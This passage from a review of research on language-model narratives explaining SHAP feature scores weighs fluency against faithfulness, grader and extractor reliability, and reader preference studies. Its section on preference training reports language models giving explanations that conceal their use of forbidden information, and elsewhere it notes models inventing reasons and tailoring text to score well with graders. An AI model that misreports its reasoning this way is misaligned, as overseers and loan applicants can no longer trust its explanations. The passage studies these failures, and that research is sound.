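Other advice made a guess sound like a fact. In one narrative, a student's perfect attendance "may signal other unmeasured factors". The proposed revision was "The model associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors". The revision is easier to read, but it turns speculation into a claim about the prediction model, and the SHAP table supports neither version. The change would not affect sign, rank or value accuracy.

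He and Martens had no reliable way to score the improvement in style, so they judged it by reading a sample of the advice and revisions. Their results therefore quantify the downside of editing for coherence but not the benefit.

### What connected prose can add

The best argument for narrative form is that a list leaves the reader to work out how the features fit together. The list for the German Credit applicant doesn't show which outcome each feature supports, or how the model reached "good risk" despite the credit amount. The narrative version makes both clear, even to a reader who knows nothing about SHAP.

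Cedro and Martens support the case with evidence from reading research that connectives can shorten reading time and improve memory and comprehension, and that unexplained jumps make a text harder to follow. But those findings concern stories and other ordinary texts. Cedro and Martens did not test their own narratives on readers, which they list among the study's limitations.

Well-written text may also reassure readers without informing them. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a type of explanation that had scored at least 4 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence in an earlier study. The explanations were about a model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote them and also acted as the readers, judging how large the forecast's error was. Some readers received the right explanation,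 some received one written for a different week, and some received only the figures.

| Explanation shown | Correct judgements | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence whatever its content, but the evidence is weak. The rise was small, and the effect of the mismatched text just missed statistical significance. In another experiment with the same task, adding the right explanation also made no significant difference to confidence.

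In a further test, which gave a clearer result, the researchers corrupted the consumption figures for earlier weeks to make the forecasts unreliable, then had the language models explain them as usual. Readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and 15% with one. The explanations described the SHAP values faithfully, so they would have passed a soundness check against the source. They also made readers slightly more likely to call genuine forecasts reliable, which suggests that the text made readers more trusting in general.

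The readers were language models, so people may react differently. The texts were also limited to six bullet points, so the study tests polished explanations in general and can't show whether a story is better or worse than a list. But it shows why a high style score can't replace a test of whether the text helps. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), which adapts explanations to different audiences, similarly distinguishes explanations that persuade users from those that agree with the evidence about the model.

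### Rewarding the word "because"

Cedro and Martens support their call for cause-effect mechanisms by quoting the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who argued that a list of earlier events explains nothing unless the events are causally relevant to the outcome. But Salmon's condition is about the events, while Cedro and Martens's measure counts words, so a false claim containing "because" scores as well as a true one.

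If a language model added "because young people rarely have other debts" to the narrative about the German Credit applicant, it would be giving a reason that is not in the SHAP table. But the text would then have four causal markers in about 124 words instead of three in 117, and if r stayed the same, its cause-effect score would improve from 223 to about 141. A developer who chose prompts by this measure would be selecting for invented reasons. The text from XAIstories with the added rules describes the good rating as "perhaps reflecting broader trends where responsible young renters can still be reliable borrowers", which no score in the applicant's SHAP table could confirm.

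Causal claims about the model are risky too, because a feature's score may not match the effect of changing that feature. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model, as it classified the sentiment of sentences. They scored its internal features with SHAP and other methods, then switched features off or strengthened them and measured the change in the model's output. Scores from the different methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but they correlated poorly with the measured effects.

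This is only one small model, and its internal features are very different from an applicant's age or income. Part of the mismatch may also come from comparing two systems, since the scores seem to come from small classifiers trained on those features, while the effects come from the language model itself. Still, Xie and Al-Moubayed give a reason not to treat agreement between scoring methods as enough to justify writing "because".

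Prose can be connected without such claims. SHAP values add up, so a table of them can support words like "but", "also" and "outweighed" when these describe how the listed scores combine. In the narrative about the German Credit applicant, her age is a "counterweight" to the credit amount, which readers can confirm from the signs and sizes of the two scores. A measure of narrative quality could count only connectives that pass this kind of check. The circular text would then score close to zero, because it has no facts for its connectives to join.

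## How far automatic graders can be trusted

Language models produced most of the soundness and completeness scores in the earlier sections, because checking narratives by hand is slow. Automatic scoring is also cheap. Zytek and colleagues paid $8.44 to write and grade all 2,197 *Explingo* narratives, about 0.4 cents each. But a language model can misread a narrative when scoring it. A lender that uses the scores to decide which narratives applicants see needs to know how often the model misreads them.

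### Two ways to score a narrative

A grader reads the source explanation and the narrative together and gives a mark. In *Explingo*, GPT-4o grades accuracy like this:

1. A program writes the SHAP scores, a note on their format, the narrative and a rubric into a prompt.
2. The grader reasons step by step and then chooses a mark from the rubric.
3. The program repeats the request five times and averages the marks.

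An extractor lists the claims in a narrative without access to the source explanation. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues give their extractor only the narrative, a description of the prediction task and a list of all the features. Fixed rules then compare the extracted claims with the SHAP table.

Suppose a narrative states that the German Credit applicant's age of 22 was the second most important factor and counted against her. A grader should mark this as inaccurate. An extractor should return "second, unfavourable, 22", and the program would then compare this with the SHAP table and find that the rank and value are right but the sign is wrong. The extractor's list therefore shows where the error is. The comparison can't go wrong, so the only risk is that the extractor misreads the text. Hiding the SHAP table from the extractor prevents one kind of misreading, because a language model that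 knows the right answer may read it into a sentence that is vague about direction.

### Testing the grader on 50 pairs

Zytek and colleagues tested the accuracy grader on 50 pairs of SHAP explanations and narratives that people had labelled. They had deliberately put errors in 16 of the narratives, a wrong value in eight and a wrong direction in the other eight. The grader agreed with the labels on 48 pairs, or 96%.

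| | Graded accurate | Graded inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled accurate (34) | 33 | 1 |
| Labelled inaccurate (16) | 1 | 15 |

Agreement on completeness, with another 50 pairs, was also 96%. Both disagreements were complete narratives that the grader marked one grade too low.

Percentage agreement can be flattering, because two graders who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

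κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 language-model judges with human experts who had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. The judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. *Explingo*'s grader has a much higher kappa. It agreed with the human labellers 96% of the time, and both called 68% of the narratives accurate, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.68² + 0.32², or 56.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565), or 0.91.

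A more serious problem is that Zytek and colleagues used the same 50 pairs to improve the prompt. They began with a simple question about accuracy, looked at which pairs the grader got wrong, and changed the wording until agreement reached at least 95%. The final figure therefore could not have been below 95%, and they report no test on new pairs.

At first, the grader marked narratives as inaccurate for leaving out some values, and it regularly missed a wrong direction if the values were right. Similar mistakes could occur with other narratives. Zytek and colleagues added an instruction for each problem, but the set contains only eight narratives with a wrong direction, too few to show that the second problem is solved. Even if the grader were tested on new pairs and missed only one of 16 faulty narratives, its true miss rate could be as high as about 30%.

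The researchers tested the fluency grader differently, without human marks. They checked whether it scored hand-written narratives higher when comparing them with samples in the same style than with samples from other sets. At first the grader gave too much weight to the subject matter, so they told it to ignore the topic. This test shows that the grader can tell styles apart, but not that its marks match people's judgements of how well a text reads.

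### When all five gradings are wrong

The grader did worse on some of GPT-4o's narratives. It gave zeros to one of the malware sets, possibly because of the word "larger". It also gave one of the two mushroom sets an average accuracy of only 1.76 out of 4 in the two best prompt settings, equivalent to a pass rate of 44%.

Zytek and colleagues read some of the mushroom narratives and blame the grader. One narrative stated that a mushroom's lack of odour and its broad gills made it more likely to be poisonous. The researchers consider this narrative correct because both features had positive scores (0.15 and 0.06), but the grader, GPT-4o, gave it zero. They speculate that safety training makes GPT-4o cautious about poisonous mushrooms.

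There are at least two other possible explanations. The grader may have relied on a prior association instead of the scores, which is the mistake behind plausible falsehoods. A hand-written sample from the same set describes the same two features as signs that a mushroom is *less* likely to be poisonous, and the grader may have associated them with that direction too. The grader may also have lacked information, because Zytek and colleagues don't list the sentence stating the model's prediction among the contents of the accuracy prompt. Without that sentence, the prompt would not have specified whether a positive score pointed towards "poisonous" or "edible".

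Grading each narrative five times did not reveal these problems. The program was set to raise an alert if fewer than four of the five marks agreed, but it never raised one. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time. Norman and colleagues found an extreme case of this in Qwen 3 8B, which had a reliability of 0.992 when it judged the same pairs of answers again. It also had the strongest bias of the 21 judges towards answers in a particular position, and it repeated that bias every time.

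In the known failures, the grader rejected narratives that were correct or arguable. These mistakes do little harm if a lender shows a chart whenever the grader rejects a narrative. Accepting a false narrative is worse, and *Explingo* gives no estimate of how often this happened, because Zytek and colleagues did not systematically label the generated narratives by hand.

### How well extractors read

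In the first of two tests of their extractor, GPT-4o, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the features in 60 tables and had GPT-4o write a narrative from each shuffled table. When they compared the claims extracted from these narratives with the original tables, all 60 narratives showed errors.

This result is weaker evidence of the extractor's accuracy than it seems. A random shuffle of four features moves about three of them on average, so the extractor could overlook most of the errors in a narrative and still flag it. Even an extractor that filled in ranks and signs at random would have flagged nearly all 60 narratives, since random answers rarely match a table.

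The other test rules out random answers. The extractor flagged eight of 60 narratives written by people. Seven of these contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, and one was correct. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues assumed that the 52 unflagged narratives were also correct, which gives one wrong flag among 53 correct narratives. But they based this assumption on the shuffling test, so any single error that the extractor overlooked would have counted as a success. A better test would be to reverse one direction in an otherwise correct narrative and check whether the extractor reports it.

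Van den Bulck and colleagues used a Grok model as their extractor because none of the narratives in their study came from that provider's models. They checked 100 extractions by hand, and 94 were fully correct. The errors in the other six were three wrong values, one wrong sign, one wrong choice of top three features and one missed probability.

Each narrative covers about three main features, so the extractor's one wrong sign in 100 narratives is an error rate of about 0.3%. That hardly matters for gpt-4o-mini, which got 29% of directions wrong. But claude-sonnet-4-6 got only 1.4% wrong, and with so small a sample, the extractor's true error rate could be nearly 2%. As narratives improve, a larger share of the measured errors may come from the extractor.

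The choice of extractor also affects the score. He and Martens had five language models each read the same 100 narratives five times.

| Extractor | Average rank accuracy | Range over five readings | Average sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 90.5–92.2% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.5% | 90.5% each time | 95.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.0% | 89.7–90.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 88.5–90.2% | 96.4% |
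| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3% | 84.7–87.5% | 94.7% |

Different extractors give average rank accuracies almost five points apart on identical texts. Two narrating models whose published scores differ by less than that may therefore be equally good if the researchers used different extractors.

He and Martens also had the five extractors vote on each claim. This lowered the number of narratives with reported errors for most models, but some misreadings remained. In the 18 cases they examined where the vote was wrong, two of the five models had read the text correctly in ten, one in four, and none in four. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right in 13 of the 18, so its results often got worse when the others could outvote it.

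Some of these misreadings may come from faults in the narratives, such as wording that leaves the order of importance unclear. An applicant has no SHAP table to check and might misread the text in the same way.

### What an extractor leaves out

The extractor does not record how large an effect the narrative describes, so it would not detect that one of the German Credit texts by GPT-4.1 understated the effect of the applicant's age. It also lists features one at a time, so it has no entry for that text's false conclusion about the whole prediction. Van den Bulck and colleagues do extract the predicted probability, but a narrative can state the probability correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

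Tone can also mislead without any false claim. Van den Bulck and colleagues measured it by counting words from a standard list of positive and negative terms:

sentiment = (positive words − negative words) / (positive words + negative words)

gpt-4.1 had shown no significant differences in accuracy between social groups. But its narratives about students at risk of failing were less positive for boys (0.37) than for girls (0.44). When the researchers relabelled the girls as boys and changed nothing else, the girls' average fell to 0.36. The measure is crude. It counts "risk" as negative even when a narrative only names the outcome "bad credit risk", which is why the researchers compare sentiment only within a dataset.

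A grader that reads the whole text could in principle catch misleading emphasis, but *Explingo*'s yes-or-no mark for accuracy has no category for it.

### Sending errors back to the writer

Researchers can also use an extractor's output to improve a narrative. A system published by He and Martens in March 2026 sends detected errors back to the language model that writes the text. The model also receives the SHAP table again, so it can look up the right answers. In another version, a program looks them up and sends the model the changes to make.

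About 30 of the 100 narratives contained errors at the start. These are the numbers that still did after two revisions:

| Language model | Error named only | Correction supplied by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14 | 7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 |

Claude and GPT-5 apparently found the right answer in the SHAP table themselves, but the other three models had to be given it. When Mistral was given only the errors, its rank accuracy fell slightly, from 89.8% to 88.7%.

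The task is harder with more features. When narratives covered eight features instead of four, rank accuracy started at 66% to 78%, depending on the model, and reached 80% to 97% after two revisions with supplied corrections.

More revisions brought little improvement for most models. He and Martens allowed up to nine revisions, but 27 narratives across the five models still had reported errors. By then, the checking limited the results more than the writing did. He and Martens read the 27 narratives and attributed the reported errors in 23 of them to misreadings by the extractor. In the other four, the feedback was confusing. For example, when a narrative introduced its least important feature with "most critically", the feedback was to move a sentence that was already in the right place.

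### Choosing and reporting by the same score

In He and Martens's main experiments, the same language model writes the revisions and extracts the claims used to guide and score them. The researchers looked for correct narratives that the extractor wrongly flagged, but deliberately did not look for faulty ones that it passed. They justify this with Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' test on shuffled tables, which used a different extractor and narratives with several errors each.

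Suppose 100 of 1,000 narratives contain errors, and the extractor can detect 80 of them. If the writer corrects everything the extractor reports, the number of faulty narratives falls from 100 to 20, but the reported number falls from 80 to zero. The score reflected most of the faulty narratives before the revisions but reflects none afterwards, because the extractor can't detect the ones that remain.

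A writer can also improve its score by making the text easier for the extractor to parse. In one narrative about a football team, Claude replaced vague wording with phrases such as "the second most impactful factor", and the extractor then identified the order correctly. This change probably helps human readers too, although it makes the prose stiffer. Other changes might raise the score without helping readers.

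*Explingo* raises the same concern, because the same grader approves the generated sample narratives and scores the new narratives that GPT-4o writes with those samples in its prompt. Some of the gain in accuracy from adding generated samples may come from copying whatever the grader tends to score highly. If the grader rejects every narrative about a subject, as it did in one malware set, no generated sample on that subject can qualify.

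The remedy is to score the final narratives with an extractor or grader that was not used to produce them, and to check by hand some of those that passed. He and Martens already had five extractors, so rescoring their final narratives with a different one would have taken little extra work.

### Do judges favour long, fluent or familiar text?

GPT-4o both wrote and graded the *Explingo* narratives, so a bias toward its own style could have raised the scores. Most evidence on such bias comes from model judges that compare two chatbot answers without a source explanation to check them against.

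*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 automatic judges with human choices on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time. Ten of the 12 judges favoured length more than people did. For overall quality, judges did not choose the longer answer more often than people when the two answers were of similar length, but they chose it 9.1 percentage points more often when one was at least twice as long as the other. The gap between judges and people was 6.5 points for naturalness and 1.4 for relevance. Longer answers also differ in content, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

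*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests judges that handle images as well as text, and pairs each answer with a wordier version that has the same meaning. Some of the judges strongly preferred the wordier version. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones.

Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They warn that they used only one set of instructions. The figure is surprisingly low, because a judge that simply agreed with people would probably share some of their preference for longer answers. It may partly reflect how the researchers coded the verdicts.

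Judges also tend to favour text from related models. Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 pairings of a judge with a model from the same family. In nine of them, the judge favoured the related model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points, after allowing for the choices of people and other judges. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4o-mini, which favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured those of an older GPT-4 by 7. The preference was strongest for overall quality (5.7 points on average) and naturalness (5.3) and weakest for safety (1.7). If narratives follow the same pattern, self-preference should affect fluency marks more than checks of whether a stated direction matches a table.

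None of these studies varies fluency while keeping the facts the same, so it is unclear whether a grader would miss a reversed direction more often in a polished narrative than in a clumsy one. Researchers could test this by inserting the same error into both.

Combining judges or asking for reasons doesn't solve these problems. The five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with one another more than with people (kappa of 0.46 against 0.28), and a majority vote among them did slightly worse than the best single judge. In 87% of cases, people who read a judge's reasons for a wrong verdict could tell which wrong verdict it had reached, so those reasons supported the mistake. When judges assessed each quality in a separate request, asking for reasons also slightly lowered their average performance, with the largest drop for truthfulness. *Explingo*'s grader also asks for reasons and assesses each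 quality separately, but it has a source explanation to check, and its developers found that step-by-step reasoning helped.

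## Which explanations readers prefer

Researchers use automatic judges in place of human readers, but when they ask readers directly, most say they prefer narratives to charts. However, an applicant can be happy with a narrative that gets the effect of her age backwards. These studies therefore provide evidence about faithfulness only if some of the explanations were false and readers had a way to detect the errors.

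### Prose compared with pictures

In their 2024 pilot study, Zytek and colleagues showed 20 people explanations of six predictions about house prices and students' performance. Each prediction came with a narrative and a bar graph, so everyone saw 12 explanations. Participants rated their agreement with statements about each one on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages:

| Statement about the explanation | Narrative | Bar graph |
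|---|---|---|
| It is clear and understandable | 4.55 | 3.57 |
| It is sufficiently detailed | 4.17 | 2.99 |
| It is useful | 4.54 | 4.07 |
| It helps me know when to trust the algorithm | 3.86 | 3.09 |
| From it, I understand how the algorithm works | 4.44 | 4.07 |

Overall, 12 participants preferred narratives, four preferred graphs and four had no preference. If the 16 people with a preference had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

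The last statement shows the weakness of such ratings. Three SHAP scores for one house can't explain how a pricing algorithm works, yet the narratives averaged 4.44 on that statement. The SHAP scores also don't indicate how accurate the model is. A reader might reasonably distrust a prediction with absurd reasons, but both formats presented the same scores, so the narratives' higher trust ratings probably reflect the impression they made.

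Zytek and colleagues used only the narratives they had rated best, so soundness hardly varied. The ratings therefore can't show whether readers would have marked down a false narrative. The narratives and bar graphs also differed in both format and content. The prompts had supplied average feature values, which a narrative could mention but a bar graph of SHAP scores normally leaves out. That may be why the gap in ratings was largest for detail.

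A larger study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* by Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), kept the picture and added text beside it. The 128 participants saw seven visualisations, including SHAP plots and heatmaps, once alone and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, participants rated their understanding of how the model worked at 3.96 out of 5, up from 3.61, and their trust in the prediction at 4.01, up from 3.76. People who rarely used explanation tools gained most. An earlier test with 63 other people and explanations by GPT-4o produced slightly larger gains, of 0.43 in understanding and 0.30 in trust.

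The texts added details that were not in the pictures. The prompt included a request for any available information on accuracy improvements, and the text beside a heatmap of a circuit board stated that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That figure could make a reader trust the prediction more without helping them understand the heatmap any better.

In the statistical analysis, almost all the gain in trust went together with the gain in perceived understanding. But the same people gave both ratings, so people who liked the text could have rated both higher. Truss and colleagues did not test comprehension or vary whether the texts were true, and they acknowledge that the texts may have created an illusion of understanding.

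### Lay readers and data scientists

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of lay people and data scientists about its XAIstories method. In one survey, 66 lay people each read two narratives that GPT-4 had written from SHAP tables, and answered yes or no to whether each was a convincing interpretation of the prediction. In another, 36 data scientists answered the same question while looking at the SHAP values and a plot. Both groups then rated the narratives on four other qualities, and the data scientists did so twice, once for their own use and once for a general audience. The table gives the shares who agreed.

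| Quality of the narratives | Lay readers | Data scientists, own use | Data scientists, for a general audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 93.2% | 77.8% | not asked |
| Easy to interpret | 92.4% | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| More confidence in understanding | 79.7% | 38.9% | 91.7% |
| Faster understanding | 87.5% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| Likely to use | 92.2% | 61.1% | 83.3% |

The lay readers had no SHAP values, so they couldn't check the direction or rank of any feature. The prompt asked GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story, and the readers' answers suggest that it wrote one. The readers could have checked feature values, which a convincing text can also get wrong. One narrative in the paper says a refused loan applicant lives in "their own house", although the data list the applicant as renting.

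The data scientists may have given lower ratings because of their expertise, or because they had the scores to compare with the text. Five objected that the narratives went beyond the facts. Six saw little added value in the narratives and found the plot and table more intuitive and efficient. Most would still use narratives for a general audience, though those readers are much less able to spot an invented reason.

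In another survey, 68 lay people saw both narratives and SHAP plots. Between 72% and 85% favoured the narratives on ease, confidence, speed and likelihood of use. This comparison was more direct, but it was again between prose and pictures.

The remaining survey comes closer to testing faithfulness. It used photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled, such as a lighthouse labelled as a missile. The 82 participants wrote their own explanations of the mistakes and compared them with GPT-4's. In one version, GPT-4 was told which part of the photograph had changed the classifier's answer when blurred. In the other, it had to guess. For the lighthouse, blurring a cloud changed the answer. When given that information, GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble a missile's trail. Without it, GPT-4 wrote that the lighthouse had an elongated shape.

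In a study by Martens and colleagues, participants found GPT-4's explanations at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases when GPT-4 had evidence about the classifier, and in 66.8% when it was guessing. The evidence added only 8.6 percentage points, so people can find an explanation convincing even when it was written without any evidence about the model. This doesn't show that they accept false explanations, because a guess can be right. The study compares both figures with 50%, which is too low a benchmark because ties count in GPT-4's favour.

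### Ratings from a language model

One of the widest gaps between narratives and SHAP output comes from a study in which a language model, gpt-oss:20b, gave all the scores, with no human readers. In *NEURON*, the system that predicts deaths among heart-failure patients, Chandrasekaran and colleagues report "human-aligned" scores of 0.807 for narratives and 0.558 for SHAP explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1. An assessment by clinicians is still to come.

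The researchers turned the SHAP scores into text so that the judge could compare them with the narratives. Each overall score is the average of four others:

| Quality | SHAP text | Narrative | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 | 1% |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 | 15% |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 | 32% |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 | 52% |

The judge rated the narratives and the SHAP text almost equally faithful. More than half of the gap comes from sensemaking, which the researchers define partly as constructing an interpretive narrative, so a list of scores could hardly do well on it. The narratives also drew on clinical notes and medical reference material that the SHAP text lacked. Their higher usefulness score may reflect this extra information rather than the prose.

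SHAP's score of 1.000 and the narratives' 94.2% measure different kinds of completeness, so they don't show that the narratives gave up some completeness to be more helpful than SHAP. The researchers also report that the language model invented information despite strict instructions. A smaller model they tried sometimes listed two heart drugs that the patient had not received.

Other high ratings for narratives also come from automatic grading. Lukassen and colleagues chose the method for their electricity explanations from an earlier study that scored 660 texts this way. Neither project can establish what clinicians or householders would prefer.

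### Satisfaction with empty explanations

People's satisfaction with an explanation may not depend on its content. Shymanski, Brue and Sen tested this in two experiments with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain nothing new. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people practised chess puzzles with a computer assistant that recommended moves. One group received placebic explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", which the recommendation already implied, and another received informative ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The informative group did better on later puzzles, but the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how much they felt the assistant had explained.

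Explanations appeared only after mistakes, so good players saw few of them, which would make any difference in satisfaction harder to detect. The later experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), avoided this by giving explanations after every practice task. It asked 189 people to choose the best ages for claiming US retirement benefits. Of these, 63 received informative explanations, 63 received placebic ones and 63 received none. The two groups given explanations rated them equally satisfying, but the group with informative ones again did better on the test.

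These placebic explanations were true but useless, so the experiments varied how informative the texts were, not whether they were sound. Shymanski and colleagues wrote the texts themselves, which gave them more control over the content than using a language model would have. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and someone who has never read a better explanation may have no reason to complain about a poor one. Loan applicants are usually in the same position.

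People may judge explanations better when they can compare them. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) used "even if" explanations of loan decisions, such as that the bank would have refused the applicant even if her income had been higher. Fifteen people saw two such explanations, one that an algorithm had scored as good and one it had scored as bad, and chose the one they found more useful. Their choices distinguished the good explanations from the bad. However, the study was very small, and all of its explanations were bare statements, so it did not test whether polished writing can outweigh content.

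Readers don't always prefer the most useful explanations. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which the design that helped people's decisions most received the worst ratings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two recent studies in which people often found a language model's self-explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. Such explanations may still be faithful, because a model can accurately describe the bad reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

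### Training models on preferences

Readers' preferences also influence future explanations, because developers use them to train language models. In a common method, people choose the better of two responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Training then makes the language model more likely to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) point out in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that a reward model receives only the text, so it can't distinguish a true account of how the language model reached its answer from an invented one.

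They tested the consequences by giving Llama 3.1 8B information along with an instruction not to use it. In one task, the prompt for a maths problem included the solution. In the other, the model had to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentioned someone's occupation, and the instruction told it not to rely on stereotypes. Ferreira and colleagues called an explanation unfaithful if all of these conditions held:

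- The answer was the correct solution or the stereotypical pronoun.
- The model no longer gave that answer when they removed the solution or the occupation.
- The explanation did not admit to using the forbidden information.

They trained the model with two reward models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. These are the shares of unfaithful explanations, measured both on single answers and on the majority of 16 sampled answers:

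| Task | Before training | After, 8B reward model | After, 27B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, single answer | 24.8% | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| Maths, majority of 16 | 27.2% | 34.0% | 33.9% |
| Pronouns, single answer | 13.7% | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Pronouns, majority of 16 | 14.1% | 9.8% | 25.0% |

The share rose in six of the eight comparisons, in one of them by less than one point, and fell in the other two. Preference training can therefore make explanations less faithful, but the effect depends on the reward model and the task.

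Choosing among finished responses can have a similar effect without any training. When the researchers sampled 16 responses to each pronoun question and kept the one the larger reward model scored highest, stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while admissions of relying on stereotypes rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. A lender that generates several narratives and sends the most appealing one should expect some of the same risk.

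Ferreira and colleagues also gave the reward model information about what had influenced the answer. If removing the forbidden information changed the answer, a program added a statement to the response saying that the answer had relied on it, and the reward model then scored the response. In 14 of 16 comparisons, training on these scores produced fewer unfaithful explanations than ordinary preference training. For single pronoun answers with the larger reward model, the share of unfaithful explanations fell from 20.8% to 10.7%. The improvement on maths was smaller and less consistent.

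Both tasks put honest explanations at a disadvantage, because they had to admit to breaking a rule. Most narratives written from SHAP tables don't have this problem, but some do. A sound narrative about the German Credit applicant has to report that her sex affected the model's output. A rater who disapproves of that might mark down the narrative for mentioning it, and training on such ratings would teach the language model to leave it out. The experiment used reward models instead of human raters, so it doesn't directly measure how people would treat an honest admission.

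Developers can reward faithfulness instead. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), this improved faithfulness scores and made explanations shorter, particularly when the model detected no influence to report. Shorter explanations leave less room for invented influences. But people in *PRIMEAPE* tended to choose the longer answer, so training on preferences may make explanations longer.

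### Crossing fluency with soundness

None of these studies had readers choose between a fluent false explanation and a plain true one. Chen and colleagues measured the plausibility and precision of the same self-explanations and found the two almost unrelated. But they used the explanations as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them, so they couldn't separate the effects of style and content.

A crossed design would do this by combining each level of fluency with each level of soundness. These four texts about the German Credit applicant show how:

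| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | Her credit amount of 3,632 counted against her, but her age of 22 counted almost as much in her favour. | Her credit amount of 3,632 counted in her favour, but her age of 22 counted almost as much against her. |
| Plain | Credit amount 3,632: towards bad risk. Age 22: towards good risk. | Credit amount 3,632: towards good risk. Age 22: towards bad risk. |

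All four texts mention the same features, so they are equally complete. The plain texts are shorter than the fluent ones, and a real study would have to match their lengths, because readers tend to favour longer texts.

Suppose readers gave these average ratings out of 5:

| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Plain | 3.5 | 2.9 |

In this invented example, fluency raises the rating by 0.9 for sound texts and 1.4 for unsound ones, an average of 1.15. Soundness raises it by 0.1 for fluent texts and 0.6 for plain ones, an average of 0.35. Readers care about soundness but hardly notice when a fluent text lacks it. Researchers who tested only fluent texts would wrongly conclude that soundness barely matters to readers.

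Readers should also choose directly between the fluent unsound text and the plain sound one. About 200 people making one choice each would give an 80% chance of detecting a real 60–40 preference. The study should use many cases, so the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one text.

In this example, the false version may sound more sensible than the true one, since many people expect a lender to count youth against an applicant. The cases should include some false directions that match common expectations and some that contradict them. Half of the readers should also receive the SHAP table, to test whether people check a narrative when they can. The other half would be in the position of most applicants, who don't see such a table.

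Changing an explanation's style without changing anything else is difficult. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations of its predictions about people's incomes and students' results. The average length and reading level were similar, but the extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language. GPT-4o had made the predictions itself, without a table of feature scores, so nobody could easily check whether soundness changed along with the style. Editing for coherence also disturbed the order of importance in He and Martens's narratives. Researchers would have to recheck every feature's direction and rank after polishing a text.

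Developers could test a reward model on the same four kinds of text before training with it. If it scored the fluent false versions higher than the plain true ones, training on its scores would reward style over truth.

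## What readers understand and which errors they notice

Ratings show how well readers think they understand an explanation. It matters at least as much whether they can tell what the model does and whether they make better decisions with its help. Suppose a loan officer reads that the German Credit applicant's age of 22 counted against her. He may feel that he understands the model's rating of her, but he will probably be wrong about how the model treats other young applicants. If he approves the loan and she repays it, his decision was still good. A sound narrative could also give him a correct picture of the model but lead him to follow a wrong prediction, because this random forest is only moderately accurate.

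Few studies measure all three outcomes. Truss and colleagues, for example, used an answer key for their seven visualisations to choose the language model with the fewest errors, but asked participants only for ratings.

### Four explanations of a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues, who brought the terms soundness and completeness to this field in 2013, also measured what people understood. They recruited 17 people without a background in computer science and played each of them up to eight recommended songs. The recommender looked for people with similar tastes among about 200,000 users of the music service Last.fm and took artists from their listening histories. A set of 100 decision trees then predicted by vote which songs by those artists the participant would like. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had chosen it.

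Participants could consult paper sheets about the system, which came in four versions:

| Version | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Certainty of the prediction | Overview of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | a sample of the 100 real trees | 15 | yes | yes |
| Medium on both | one tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | yes | no |
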